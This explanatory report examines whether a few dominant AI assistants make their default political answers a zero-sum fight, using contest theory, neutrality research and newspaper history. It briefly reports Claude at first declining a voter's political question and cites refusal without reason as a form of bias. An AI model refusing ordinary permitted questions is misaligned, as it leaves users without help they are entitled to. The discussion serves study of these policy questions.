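# Few AI Assistants, Many Users: Does Market Concentration Turn Default Behavior into a Political Fight?

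## How an assistant's defaults are set and why people fight over them

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks that users describe in ordinary language. The best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Others include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX. Each runs on a large language model, a neural network that learned to produce text by processing an enormous amount of it.

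People usually don't tell an assistant what values, tone or viewpoint they want in an answer, so they get its default behavior. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character and conduct it wants from its models, defines this as what Claude does "absent specific instructions". OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes defaults as "overridable starting points", the assistant's best guess when neither the user nor the developer has stated a preference.

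People rarely mind who chose an assistant's defaults, except on subjects such as abortion, immigration or the conduct of elections. Because a handful of companies make the assistants that most people use, some worry that this concentration turns the choice of defaults into a political contest that one side wins at the other's expense.

### Where default behavior comes from

An assistant's defaults start with its training data. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, a test of chatbots for The Washington Post, notes that most models learn from large collections of internet text and that companies can choose what to include. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told Schaul that this data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic people. A model trained only on this data, called a "base model", has little default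 behavior. It continues whatever text it gets, in roughly the same voice.

Feedback makes a model's behavior more consistent. Companies hire workers to score the model's answers, then train it further to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A model can also do the scoring, using written principles. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that Anthropic uses its constitution directly in training, both to rank responses and to produce synthetic data (example text that a model writes).

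This stage probably adds some political lean. Potter, Lai and colleagues (2024) ran a simulated US presidential vote on 18 models and found a preference for the Democratic nominee. In answers about the candidates' policies, the lean was stronger in models that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow requests, than in their base versions. These were 2024 models, and the comparison doesn't isolate which part of the tuning was responsible. Still, it's a reason to doubt that anyone deliberately chose the lean, since raters who reward answers for sounding considerate may also be rewarding particular political views.

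Developers choose some of an assistant's defaults in a written specification of the values and rules the model should follow. OpenAI's is the Model Spec. It sets out a "chain of command" that gives every instruction a level of authority, and the model should follow the higher one when two conflict. A few hard rules sit at the top, and no user can override them to get help making a bomb. Most of the rest are defaults. The model may adjust tone and style to the context, but it should change its defaults of truthfulness and objectivity only when someone explicitly asks, because OpenAI says these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes".

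OpenAI says it writes down how even capable models should behave because intelligence alone doesn't tell a model which trade-offs to make among values. In mathematics, it says, intelligence can often replace detailed rules because there is a right answer to find. This concedes the political critic's main premise, that someone decides the default on contested questions.

According to Askell and colleagues, Anthropic has decided that people across the political spectrum should rightly see Claude as fair. Claude should give balanced information on political questions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and give its opinions only when asked. This balance is also a default, which operators (the companies that build products on Claude) can turn off, for instance in an app that supplies one-sided material for debate practice.

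A specification is also a statement of intent, and models don't always follow it. OpenAI says it usually writes the Model Spec zero to three months ahead of what its models do, and that training can lag behind a revision, accidentally teach something inconsistent with the spec, or produce the right answers for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. A pressure group that got its favorite sentence into the Model Spec would still have to check whether the models' answers reflected it.

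Finally, a company can set defaults through the system prompt, instructions that it places before each conversation and that the user usually doesn't see. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) explains that the company first rewards the model in training for responses that reflect certain traits, including even-handedness, and then uses system prompts to add explicit instructions on political neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai. According to Fortune (2025), those instructions have included using neutral terminology and being able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating an opponent's view well enough that the opponent would accept it as their own.

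Editing a system prompt takes minutes, far less time than training a model, and can change every conversation that follows. xAI said, according to VentureBeat, that someone altered Grok's prompt without authorization at about 3:15 one morning in May 2025. The system prompt is therefore where one person, or one angry caller, could have the most influence over an assistant's defaults.

These layers make "the default" hard to measure. Schaul queried the models through a programming interface, with a short system prompt that capped answers at 30 words. An Anthropic spokesperson objected that most people don't use the company's products this way. That's a fair objection, since a person typing into Claude.ai gets Anthropic's system prompt and more room for context. But plenty of people also use these models inside other companies' apps, where Anthropic's prompt is absent and the operator's may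 not mention politics.

### One question, three possible defaults

Suppose someone types "Are voter ID laws fair?" and adds nothing else. These laws require people to show identification to vote. Supporters say they prevent fraud and build confidence in results. Opponents say they keep eligible people from voting, especially poor and minority citizens. Parts of the dispute are factual, such as how many eligible voters lack the documents and how often people impersonate voters. But someone who knew all the figures would still have to decide how many wrongly excluded voters a given amount of security is worth. Andrew Hall, a Stanford researcher who studies how Americans perceive slant in AI answers, told Schaul that on most political questions you have to add your values to the facts.

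An assistant can decline the question, lay out both cases, or take a side.

Declining looks like the safe choice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) tells of Mia Taylor, a Los Angeles County voter who photographed her ballot and asked Claude whom to vote for. Claude declined at first. Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, then asked it to find well-regarded progressive groups and help with strategic options, and it came back with links to sources. The refusal was a default in the strict sense, because one more request got around it. A voter who didn't think to make that request would have left with nothing. And refusing isn't obviously neutral. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts declining a political question without a valid reason as one of five forms of political bias. Covering one side more fully than the other is another, and so is presenting political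 opinions as the model's own. (The remaining two concern the user: dismissing their viewpoint, and amplifying it.)

By that standard, the right default for voter ID is to present both cases. Somebody still has to choose which arguments to include, what order to put them in, and whether to say "election integrity" or "voter suppression". Schaul reports that many scholars argue a middle position is itself a position and tends to benefit the stronger side. Somebody also has to decide which questions deserve two sides. Gemini, the most consistent both-sides model in Schaul's test, gave arguments for and against using the US military to conquer new territory for resources, and was the only model to offer any arguments in favor.

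An answer can take a side without saying anything false. In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall shows three models' answers on whether the United States should abolish the death penalty. Survey respondents saw the answer from Qwen, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, as quite left-slanted, Gemini's as neutral, and Amazon Nova's as fairly right-slanted. Stanford Graduate School of Business quotes an answer that users read as left-leaning. It said that ending the death penalty "promotes fairness", and much of its slant came from leaving out victims' families and deterrence.

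Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that there is "no agreed-upon definition of political bias". People can still dislike some defaults more than others. A supporter of voter ID laws might put up with a both-sides answer but be furious at one that calls the laws racist. From here on, "stakes" means the gap, for one political side, between the default it would like and the one its opponents would like.

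The stakes are higher for an assistant than for a teacher answering the voter ID question in one class, because the assistant's default answer reaches everyone who asks and hasn't told it to respond differently. Askell and colleagues suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message, since its decisions about how to respond are "more like policies than individual choices".

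### What "model monoculture" can mean

People use the phrase for three different situations, and the political argument changes with the one they have in mind.

One is vendor concentration, where a few companies hold most of the use. This is the ordinary antitrust sense, and market shares measure it.

Another is behavioral similarity, where models from different companies give much the same answers. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) studies a related problem, that a single model's output is narrower than the data it learned from. It reports that the narrowing had a similar extent and direction in several models, including Llama, Vicuna and ChatGPT-4. A more recent review of the evidence, in *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026), names post-training (the feedback stage and whatever else follows the initial learning from text) as the cause that researchers have identified most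 consistently. Companies also set their assistants' defaults during post-training.

Similarity between assistants may also be hard to change. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) describes experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini, Khanna and Shorrer in which language models played coordination games. The models stayed about as similar to one another even when the payoffs rewarded being different, while human players diverged. This suggests that rewarding variety in a prompt isn't enough to produce it. The experiments don't show what companies will do, because companies can retrain a model if they see money in standing out.

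The remaining sense is many products built on one underlying model. Developers can reach Claude through Anthropic's own platform or through cloud services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and sell what they build under their own names. A hundred apps could then share one set of defaults without their users knowing it. This sense is closest to the original academic concern. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021, as *When Shippers Become Algorithms* summarizes it, that when many decision makers adopt the same algorithm, everyone can end up worse off even if it beats each alternative, because the errors now coincide. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) examined whether the same people then get the same bad outcome everywhere. Sharing training data reliably made outcomes more alike. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that developers adapt to many tasks,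 had mixed results that depended heavily on the method of adaptation. So a shared model doesn't guarantee shared defaults, at least on the paper's fairness tests, which didn't involve politics.

Market concentration and uniform answers don't always occur together. Ten companies of equal size might all give the same answer on voter ID. One dominant company might give different answers to different users, because the users changed their settings or the company adjusted the model for them. Breaking up a dominant company wouldn't help people who object to an answer that all ten companies give.

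### Early forecasts of a fight

In November 2022, about two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark predicted the fight in *Import AI 309*, an issue of his newsletter (Clark, 2022). He was discussing a study of image generators. The researchers had found that prompts naming an occupation produced stereotyped images even without mentioning race or gender, and that the images exaggerated the biases in the underlying data. OpenAI had tried to correct for this in its own generator by randomly adding demographic terms to users' prompts, but the fix proved fragile.

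Clark concluded that the problem was as much social as technical, and that the coming years would bring "endless political battles about what the 'correct' biases are". He expected as many approaches as there are ideologies, and a "fractal ecosystem of models". He also expected providers to "shapeshift" a single model to show different biases in different markets, so the same vendor would offer varied defaults.

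In January 2024, Axios' *AI's next fight is over whose values it should hold*, which drew on conversations at the World Economic Forum in Davos, argued that every step in making a model requires a choice about whose values to respect. A company that says its chatbot respects human life, for example, still has to decide what the chatbot says about abortion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, indicated that the company would be open to adjusting answers for different users or countries, which is fairly close to Clark's shapeshifting. Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, was more worried that the public couldn't see how companies were making these choices or whom they had consulted.

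The ecosystem of many models has only partly arrived. Researchers at Brookings, a Washington think tank, found new chatbots on conservative social media sites, but they performed unevenly. In late 2025, Hall thought the market could still move toward either many models that compete on ideology or a few large ones that try to appear neutral.

### The claim in four links

Clark expected the battles and the many models to arrive together. The argument about concentration says something else, that many models would bring the battles to an end, or at least cool them. Written out, it has four links:

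1. A few assistants account for most use.
2. Their default behavior therefore matters a great deal.
3. Political actors therefore fight harder over it.
4. Spreading control over defaults would calm the fight.

Market data provides fairly direct evidence about the first link. The second link requires both audits and experiments. Audits put the same political questions to rival assistants. If the rivals answer alike, defaults are more concentrated than the number of vendors suggests. Experiments test whether the answers change anyone's mind. If they don't, there is little reason to fight over defaults, though politicians might still do so if they believe the answers influence people.

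The third link is hard to test. Case reports of chatbot controversies and government documents can show who fought and what they demanded, but it is hard to tell from them whether anyone fought harder because a few assistants dominate. AI's fame and the existing bitterness of American politics could also explain how hard people fought. Separating these explanations would require a less concentrated market for comparison, and the closest one available is the history of newspapers and broadcasting. Researchers can at least use formal theory to work out the conditions under which a bigger prize draws more effort.

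Evidence on the fourth link comes from whether people use their existing freedom to switch assistants or change settings, and from how well federation works, where many independent bodies run their own versions of a shared system. This link doesn't follow from the other three. A voter who dislikes what an assistant says about ID laws can switch to another, but switching won't help if the voter objects to what assistants tell other people.

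## Theory: when a shared default produces a zero-sum contest

Economists call a situation a "contest" when rivals spend effort to win a prize and the losers don't get their effort back, as in lawsuits, lobbying and wars. *The theory of contests*, Corchón's survey of the field, gives an example from politics in which two parties advertise to win office, and each party's chance of winning equals its share of all the advertising. This formula goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, and applying it to assistants takes only a little algebra.

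The model below is an illustration made for this report, using Tullock's standard contest and invented numbers. It can show which steps in the argument about concentration follow from the others and which need their own evidence, but it can't measure how hard people really fight over chatbots.

### Two camps, one default

Suppose everyone uses the same assistant, and two political camps each want to set its default on subjects like voter ID. Let V be how much each camp values getting its own default instead of its opponents', measured in the same units as effort (money, staff time, political favors).

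If one camp spends x and the other spends y, the first camp's chance of winning is x/(x + y), and its expected gain after costs is

V · x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of effort raises that chance by y/(x + y)². The camp should keep adding effort until this increase, multiplied by V, equals one unit. The camps are in the same position, so they put in equal effort. Setting x = y turns the condition into V/(4x) = 1, so each camp puts in V/4, for a total of V/2.

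With V = 100, each camp spends 25 for an even chance at 100 and comes out 25 ahead on average. If they tossed a coin instead, each would come out 50 ahead on average. The contest uses up 50 in total without changing the odds. But neither camp gains by quitting alone, because a camp that spends nothing against an opponent's 25 is certain to lose. Corchón points out that both sides of an evenly matched contest gain from a ban on it.

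Strictly speaking, this contest is negative-sum, because one camp's win is the other's loss and the effort is lost as well. Effort also grows in proportion to the prize. At least in theory, this supports the third link in the argument about concentration, that people fight harder over a default that matters more. The waste grows with the number of camps. By Corchón's formula, three equal camps together put in effort worth two thirds of V, and a large number of camps put in effort worth nearly all of it.

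### Why more providers may not help

If users are divided equally among n providers, each of which sets its own default, winning over one provider is worth only V/n, so each camp spends V/(4n) on it. Across all n providers, each camp still spends V/4. With ten providers, a camp spends 2.5 on each and 25 in all, and total effort is still 50. Fragmentation alone doesn't reduce total effort, because the value of each prize falls in proportion to the number of prizes.

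Having more providers can reduce the fighting if each contest has a fixed cost, F. A camp that wants to influence a company has to find out who writes its specification, get a meeting and keep someone on the job, however small the company is. With n providers, a camp's gain from each contest, before paying F, is V/(4n). If V = 100 and F = 2, the gain covers the fixed cost only when n is below 100/(4 × 2), or 12.5. Both camps will therefore fight over every provider if there are 12, but not if there are 13.

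Before the fight stops, however, it gets more expensive:

| Providers | Prize at each | Effort, both camps | Fixed costs, both camps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 4 | 54 |
| 5 | 20 | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| 12 | 8.3 | 50 | 48 | 98 |

So in this model, a country that moved from one dominant assistant to five would see more resources go into the fight. Fragmentation would bring peace only if the market split among many more assistants.

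Even 13 providers might not be enough. Suppose each camp can see whether the other has entered the contest before deciding how much to spend. A camp that enters alone wins all of V/n with almost no effort, whereas a coin toss would have given it half on average. The extra half exceeds the fixed cost of 2 as long as there are fewer than 25 providers. With 20 providers, there would be no visible fight, but the first camp to enter at each company might control its default.

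A single law covering every provider reverses this result. It restores the prize to 100 for one fixed cost, so each camp can expect a net gain of 23. Both camps then have reason to fight in the legislature over 20 companies that were each too small to be worth lobbying. A federal purchasing rule has the same effect if suppliers would rather not maintain a separate model for the government.

Contests can also merge without state involvement. If a hundred apps run on one model and keep its defaults, n is 1. Companies that train on similar text may also share a weak point. *Narrowing the Horizon* cites a test in which the answers of 27 models contained a narrower set of claims than even a basic web search. If their training text is the reason, a camp that could change that text could influence many models without lobbying anybody.

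### Opting out, and other people's assistants

Users can also avoid the default by switching to another assistant or changing their settings. If a fraction a of users does so, and the camps care only about people who still get the default, the prize falls to V(1 − a).

But people often care what other people's assistants say. Let e be the weight that the camps put on the assistants of users who have opted out, from 0 (none of our business) to 1 (as important as anyone's). The prize is then

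V[(1 − a) + ea]

With a = 0.6 and e = 0.5, the prize is 100 × (0.4 + 0.3) = 70, and total effort falls from 50 to 35. With e = 0 it falls to 20. With e = 1 it stays at 50, however many people opt out. (The 0.6 is there to make the arithmetic easy, and is no estimate of how many people change their settings.)

The ea term counts toward the prize only if the winner can change what other people's customized assistants say, for instance through a rule that forbids certain settings. If nobody can change this, the prize is 40, however much the camps care. Opting out can therefore reduce the conflict in two ways: people can stop caring about each other's assistants, or the law can prevent the winner from controlling them.

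The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 how this sort of concern can conflict with personal freedom. In his example, a prude and a libertine have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each decides about his own reading, the libertine reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead. A society therefore can't always let people choose their own reading and also give them whatever they all prefer.

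The problem comes entirely from preferences about what the other man reads, and it disappears when e is 0. One common reply to Sen is that a free society should ignore such preferences when it decides who may read what. For assistants, this would mean protecting users' settings whichever camp wins the fight over the default. The camps would still have these preferences, but their effort would gain them nothing.

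### Where the model breaks

Under Tullock's rule, the two camps never both stay out of the contest. If neither spends anything, either can win everything by spending a penny, so one of them always does. Under other rules, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two camps' efforts, so a penny barely changes it and both camps may spend nothing. Nobody knows which rule is closer to how AI companies respond to pressure.

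The numbers are also calculated as if each camp were one person. Real camps are made up of people who would each prefer that someone else contribute. Suppose each side has a thousand people who each value the win at 0.1, for the same total of 100, and who decide individually how much to contribute. If costs rise in proportion to effort, Corchón's equations imply that each camp spends only what a single member would, 0.025 instead of 25. A full-scale fight over defaults needs organizers who can get their supporters to contribute, or politicians with something of their own to gain.

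Equal stakes matter too. If one camp values the default at 100 and the other at 30, total effort drops to about 23. The keener camp wins 77 percent of the time and averages about 59 after subtracting its effort, more than the 50 it would get from a coin toss. According to Corchón, the keener camp has no reason to accept a truce once its stake exceeds about 2.4 times the opponent's.

The provider in this account also has no role except to give way to pressure. A real company has its own views and can lose customers on whichever side it offends. Economic models of media slant start from these two facts.

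### Fighting by exaggeration

Effort in a contest can take forms other than money. In *The Battling Influencers Game*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) study rivals who pull one shared model toward their values by misreporting them. Each rival has a target and submits a position within fixed limits, and the model's final position is a weighted average of the submissions.

Suppose two rivals have equal weight in setting a model on a scale from 0 to 6, and one wants it at 2 while the other wants it at 4. If both are honest, the model settles at 3. But the first can get exactly 2 by claiming to want 0. If the second responds by claiming to want 6, the model returns to 3. Both have then lied as much as the scale allows, and neither has gained anything. Wu and colleagues prove that this pattern is general. When all the targets differ, at most one rival stops short of the scale's limits, and that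 rival, if there is one, gets exactly what it wanted.

They also simulated the process with the kind of feedback that companies use in training. Two simulated raters with mildly different values, −0.1 and 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1, each compared 10,000 pairs of answers. When both rated honestly, the model ended up at about 0.10. The raters then took turns changing their ratings to counter each other, and after three turns they were rating as if their values were −1 and 1. The model ended up at 0.024, a small gain for the rater at −0.1 at the other's expense. A developer who took those ratings at face value would greatly overestimate how polarized the public is.

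Companies mostly choose and pay their own raters, so this is more of a worry for channels anyone can use, such as feedback buttons and public consultations. Written specifications have a similar weakness. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) warns that a prompt or constitution becomes more open to lobbying and wedge politics when people can add any phrase to it, such as an instruction to be "based" (internet slang for unapologetic about one's opinions).

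### An answer both sides can accept

So far each camp has had only two possible outcomes, its own default or its opponents'. A third option could make the contest much less zero-sum.

Imagine three answers to the voter ID question. The first wins approval from 80 percent of people who support the laws and 30 percent of those who oppose them. For the second, those percentages are reversed. The third sets out both cases, and 65 percent of each side approve of it.

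If the two one-sided answers were the only options, any gain for one side would be a loss for the other, since the figures add up to 110 either way. The third answer raises the total to 130 and gives each side 65. That is better for both than a coin toss between the one-sided answers, which would give each side 55 on average. A contest would leave each with only 42.5 on average, because with stakes of 50 each side would spend 12.5.

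*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) calls an answer like the third one "maximum equal approval" and proposes it as the default on controversial questions. It suggests asking people on each side whether an answer fairly includes their view, then choosing the answer with the highest level of approval that all sides share. The level has to be high because an answer that only 20 percent of each side liked would be useless, even though approval was equal. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a precise rule. It first discards any answer if another has higher approval on one side and no lower approval on the other. From the remaining answers, it selects the one with the smallest gap in approval between the sides.

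They then tested the idea on 7,434 Americans and 20 issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. Each participant stated a position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each, without knowing which model had written it. On every issue, at least one answer averaged above 0.60 with both sides, after ratings were converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

The averages across issues look a lot like the invented example, with smaller gaps:

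| Answer | Average rating, more conservative side | Average rating, more liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written from the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written from the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| One short paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 |

Each side gives up only 0.06 by accepting the balanced answer instead of its own. If it fights and loses, it is 0.21 worse off than with balance. A camp that cared only about these averages would need to believe it had a nearly 80% chance of winning before fighting made sense, even if fighting used no resources.

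The averages are encouraging, but some topics were harder. When participants got the balanced answer instead of their own side's, conservatives' approval fell by 26 percent on abortion, and liberals' fell by 14 percent on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people disapproving of the other side being included at all. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one participant objected that "There are not two sides of this coin".

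On some questions, a balanced answer might be so unpopular that both camps would rather fight. Stray guesses that the best equal answer might win only 20 percent approval from each side on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide. Suppose each one-sided answer got 80 percent approval from its own side and 5 percent from the other. An even chance of getting either one-sided answer would then be worth 42.5 to each camp. Even after subtracting the resources it would use in a full contest, each camp would keep about 24, more than the 20 it would get from the equal answer.

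Survey respondents also rated an answer they had just read themselves. They weren't asked whether they would be content for everyone else to get the same answer. Someone might be happy to read both cases on abortion but not want a teenager to read them. The ratings therefore provide little evidence about e.

### Is that neutral?

Like the scholars Schaul cites, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI is Impossible* that a middle position is still a position and that doing nothing favors the stronger side. They add that the idea of neutrality rests on values such as tolerance and civility, which not everybody shares. They also argue that nobody could confirm that an answer was neutral, since its consequences are uncertain and its author's intentions are hidden. The practical problems they list are biased data, biased raters and a model that can answer the same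 question differently each time.

Maximum equal approval avoids some of these objections. It uses surveys to find the answer, wherever it lies on the political spectrum, so it doesn't need a midpoint between left and right. An answer that both sides find unhelpful will lose to one that both like better, so it doesn't reward doing nothing either.

But the objection about values stands. Giving each side equal weight is a moral choice, and Stray defends it as one, arguing that people have equal dignity even if their views aren't equally good. The results are odd when the sides differ in size, because a group with a tenth of the population gets as much say over the answer as the other nine tenths. Stray and colleagues note that a developer could weight approval by group size instead, but then someone has to choose between the two rules, and the camps are likely to disagree about that too.

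Someone also has to decide which groups count as sides. Stray thinks it may be practical to consider only three to five groups per question, which means leaving out views that count as fringe, as Wikipedia's editors do. He calls this perhaps the most challenging part of the proposal and also a vulnerability, because an adversary could try to convince the model that a position has far more supporters than it does. A group that can't win the default can also fight to have its opponents' views treated as fringe.

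Fisher and colleagues argue that developers can still approximate neutrality, quoting the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that it "can be a matter of degree". They describe eight ways to do so, each with drawbacks. Refusing to answer is clear and treats the sides alike, but it frustrates users and could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Presenting every reasonable view informs people, but it makes answers long and makes weak claims look as good as strong ones. Their list also includes "neutrality through diversity", which applies to the whole market and requires enough variation among models without requiring anything of any single model.

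An approximately neutral default is enough to weaken the contest, because the effort each camp puts in depends on the distance between the defaults that the camps might end up with. If custom or a published standard keeps every plausible default close to the balanced one, the camps have less to win.

### What research on hiring algorithms adds

Most of the theory about "algorithmic monoculture" concerns employers and lenders who all use the same software, and most of its conclusions don't apply to politics.

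The best-known result comes from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is somewhat more accurate. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second has to take the runner-up from the same list. It might have done better with its own ranking, because the top candidate in an independent ranking can be a better choice than the runner-up in the shared one. A more accurate algorithm can therefore leave both firms with worse hires on average. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, under fairly mild conditions, this can happen even when each firm would choose the algorithm whatever the other did.

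The loss from shared advice is probably small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in a hiring market with shared advice and finds no grave risk to overall welfare. Raghavan has also since become less worried about the subject, and *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) rejects several of the usual objections. For example, if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or ninety, which counters the criticism that a shared algorithm shuts the same unlucky people out everywhere.

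This reassurance depends on the number of jobs being fixed, and political answers have no such limit. Hedden and Raghavan contrast jobs with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. Similarly, every assistant can leave the same argument about voter ID out of its answers, and no rule requires one assistant to include what another omits.

The hiring models' idea of accuracy applies only partly to AI assistants. The models assume that some candidates really are better, so independent judges can correct each other's mistakes. That reasoning works for factual questions about voter ID. If every assistant gives the same wrong figure for voters without documents, a user can't discover the error by comparing assistants. But the reasoning doesn't extend to the value judgment that remains once the figures are known.

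Hedden and Raghavan show that when everyone picks whatever looks best so far, separate groups that learn independently are more likely to find the best option than one group that pools its information. An unlucky early result can permanently put a single group off a good option. A political argument could be lost in a similar way if every assistant learned to leave it out. They also find that in hiring, a single algorithm built by combining many independent ones can match or beat the separate ones. The closest equivalent in an assistant is an answer that presents several sides.

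In the hiring models, the firms all want good employees, and nobody tries to control the algorithm. Even a proof that monoculture in hiring is harmless would therefore not rule out a contest over defaults.

### Two ideas of democracy

If people can't agree on a default, they could vote on it. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, argues that this confuses two ideas of democracy. In the pluralist idea, people with very different beliefs share control over how the state governs them, and none of them can force their vision of a good life on the rest. In the homogenizing idea, good people already agree on what is right, and democracy means finding out what that is and making everyone go along.

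Masley imagines a town where 80 percent of people are Catholic and 10 percent are Muslim, and where residents vote on everything that gets built. If the Muslims want to buy land for a mosque, they will probably lose the vote, even though no Catholic would have to enter it. Here e is high, and the vote gives the majority a way to act on it.

Masley says the same of assistants. A model that answered as the median American would be unsure about evolution and more conservative than most advocates of democratic AI expect. Masley thinks it would be better for communities with radically different beliefs to have their own powerful models, none of which is presented as speaking for everyone. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) criticizes the present arrangement on similar grounds. It welcomes the fact that developers now publish the values they aim for, but objects that they apply those values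 to every user, whatever the user's culture or moral outlook.

This answer to the contest is appealing because it gives each camp its own prize. It's also easier to accept for people whose values the big models already reflect. Masley admits to sharing many values with other "coastal elite city dwellers" and being glad to see those values in the models.

Stray's more practical objection is that no designer can work out the right partisan answer to every question in advance. Few American conservatives or progressives have a settled view on which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to, but a partisan assistant would still need a default for that question and thousands like it. Researchers have found that models answer it differently in Armenian and in Azerbaijani. Stray and colleagues add that they would prefer one source that everyone trusts to several that are each trusted by a different hostile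 group. They want enough of the widely used models to be neutral, not every model.

The mosque example may also make pluralism look easier to defend than it is for assistants. A mosque doesn't set its neighbors' taxes, but if an assistant changes how its users vote, people who never use it have to live under the government those users help elect. They are then doing more than meddling when they object to what it says. How well the pluralist answer works therefore depends partly on whether assistants change votes.

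## What newspapers and broadcasting show about pluralism

A few newspapers and stations once supplied most people's political news. Countries found two ways to stop one side from controlling all of it, which German broadcasting lawyers call external and internal pluralism. Under external pluralism, each outlet may take a side as long as the other sides have outlets too. Under internal pluralism, a single outlet has to present several sides itself. For voter ID laws, external pluralism would mean one assistant that defends the laws and another that attacks them, while internal pluralism would mean a single assistant that gives both cases.

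Nineteenth-century American newspapers were openly partisan. In 1872, the Detroit Post declared that its mission was to meet the demands of Michigan's Republicans "and to advance their cause", according to Microeconomic Insights' *Competition and ideological diversity*. Broadcasting was mostly nonpartisan, because frequencies were limited. In Britain, newspapers can still campaign for any party, while broadcasters, including private ones, must be impartial on political controversies.

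### Would one owner offer more variety than two?

In 1952 the economist Peter Steiner showed why two competing owners might provide less variety than a single owner. *The media and advertising* (Anderson and Gabszewicz, 2005) illustrates his model with an audience in which 67 percent of people will watch only game shows and the rest will watch only sports. Two competing channels both air game shows, because half of the game-show audience is 33.5 percent of viewers, slightly more than the 33 percent who watch sports. A monopolist with two channels gains nothing by splitting its own game-show audience, so it puts sports on the second channel and reaches everyone.

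This result is fragile, because a third competing channel would show sports rather than split the game-show audience three ways and get only 22 percent of all viewers. In 1977 Jack Beebe also questioned the assumption that viewers switch off when their favorite isn't on. If sports fans will watch a game show when no sports are on, a monopolist needs only one program, while competitors still have a reason to offer different ones.

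Users of AI assistants are probably more like Beebe's viewers. Someone who dislikes an assistant's answer on voter ID may well keep using it to fix spreadsheets, so a monopolist would have little commercial reason to build a second default for that person.

Radio offers some evidence for Steiner. In 1996 Congress relaxed the limits on how many stations one company could own in a city, and many mergers followed. *Mergers, Station Entry, and Programming Variety in Radio Broadcasting* compares 243 US markets in 1993 and 1997. Over those years the average Herfindahl index, a standard measure of concentration, rose by almost 65 percent in major markets. Concentration reduced the number of new stations but increased the variety of programming, probably because an owner with several stations gives them different formats to leave no gap for a rival. But this variety is in program formats, and an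 owner willing to run both a country station and a rock station might not want to run both a left-wing and a right-wing one.

The best evidence on political variety comes from American newspapers in 1924, when radio was new and most papers had, or had once had, a declared party. *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson, 2014) covers 1,338 daily papers and 1,910 small and medium-sized cities, about half of which had no daily. Of the 338 cities with more than one daily, 54 percent had at least one Republican and one Democratic paper.

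Readers wanted papers that agreed with them. Where the Republican vote was 10 percentage points higher, Republican papers sold 10 percent more relative to Democratic ones. But a new paper also had a reason to avoid the side an existing paper had taken. The publisher James E. Scripps said in 1879 that a Democratic paper could succeed alongside an existing Republican one, or the reverse, but that he knew of no case where a new paper had replaced the one it copied.

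These two forces are hard to separate, because a strongly Republican city may attract two Republican papers, making it look as if competition had no effect. Gentzkow and colleagues therefore paired each city with a similar one in the same state, 100 to 400 kilometers away, which is close enough to share its politics but too far to share its newspapers. When a city's first paper was Republican, the second paper in the paired city was Republican 64 percent of the time. When the first was Democratic, the figure was 31 percent. Within a single city, the figures were 51 and 48 percent. The effect of local taste almost disappeared there, probably because the second paper was avoiding the first paper's affiliation.

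They then built a model of the market and changed one thing at a time:

| Scenario | Cities with papers from both parties | Households reading both |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 143 | 2.9% |
| Papers choose a party as if they had no rivals | 68 | 1.4% |
| Papers choose a party as if readers were evenly split | 211 | 3.8% |
| One owner runs every paper in a city | 62 | 1.1% |
| Government pays the best subsidy per copy | 704 | 13.3% |

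Competition roughly doubled political diversity among newspapers, while the pull of local majorities reduced it by about as much. Single ownership lowered diversity, mainly because a single owner published fewer papers. When that owner did run several, together they covered both parties about as often as competing papers did, which gives some support to Steiner's argument that a monopolist has reason to offer variety.

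The model's baseline of 143 cities is well below the 183 in the actual data. In their summary for Microeconomic Insights, the researchers say it would be "silly" to apply their exact estimates to current policy. They do expect the broader lesson to last, which is that a market left alone may supply too few outlets and too little diversity.

In related work, they found that a partisan paper's arrival or closure didn't change either party's expected vote share, and that parties in power had at most a limited influence on which side local papers took. They do note a study by Maria Petrova that found patronage influenced newspapers in the late 1800s. Still, if a city's only newspaper couldn't change its election results, parties had less to gain from controlling a concentrated press than it seemed.

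### What competition does to slant

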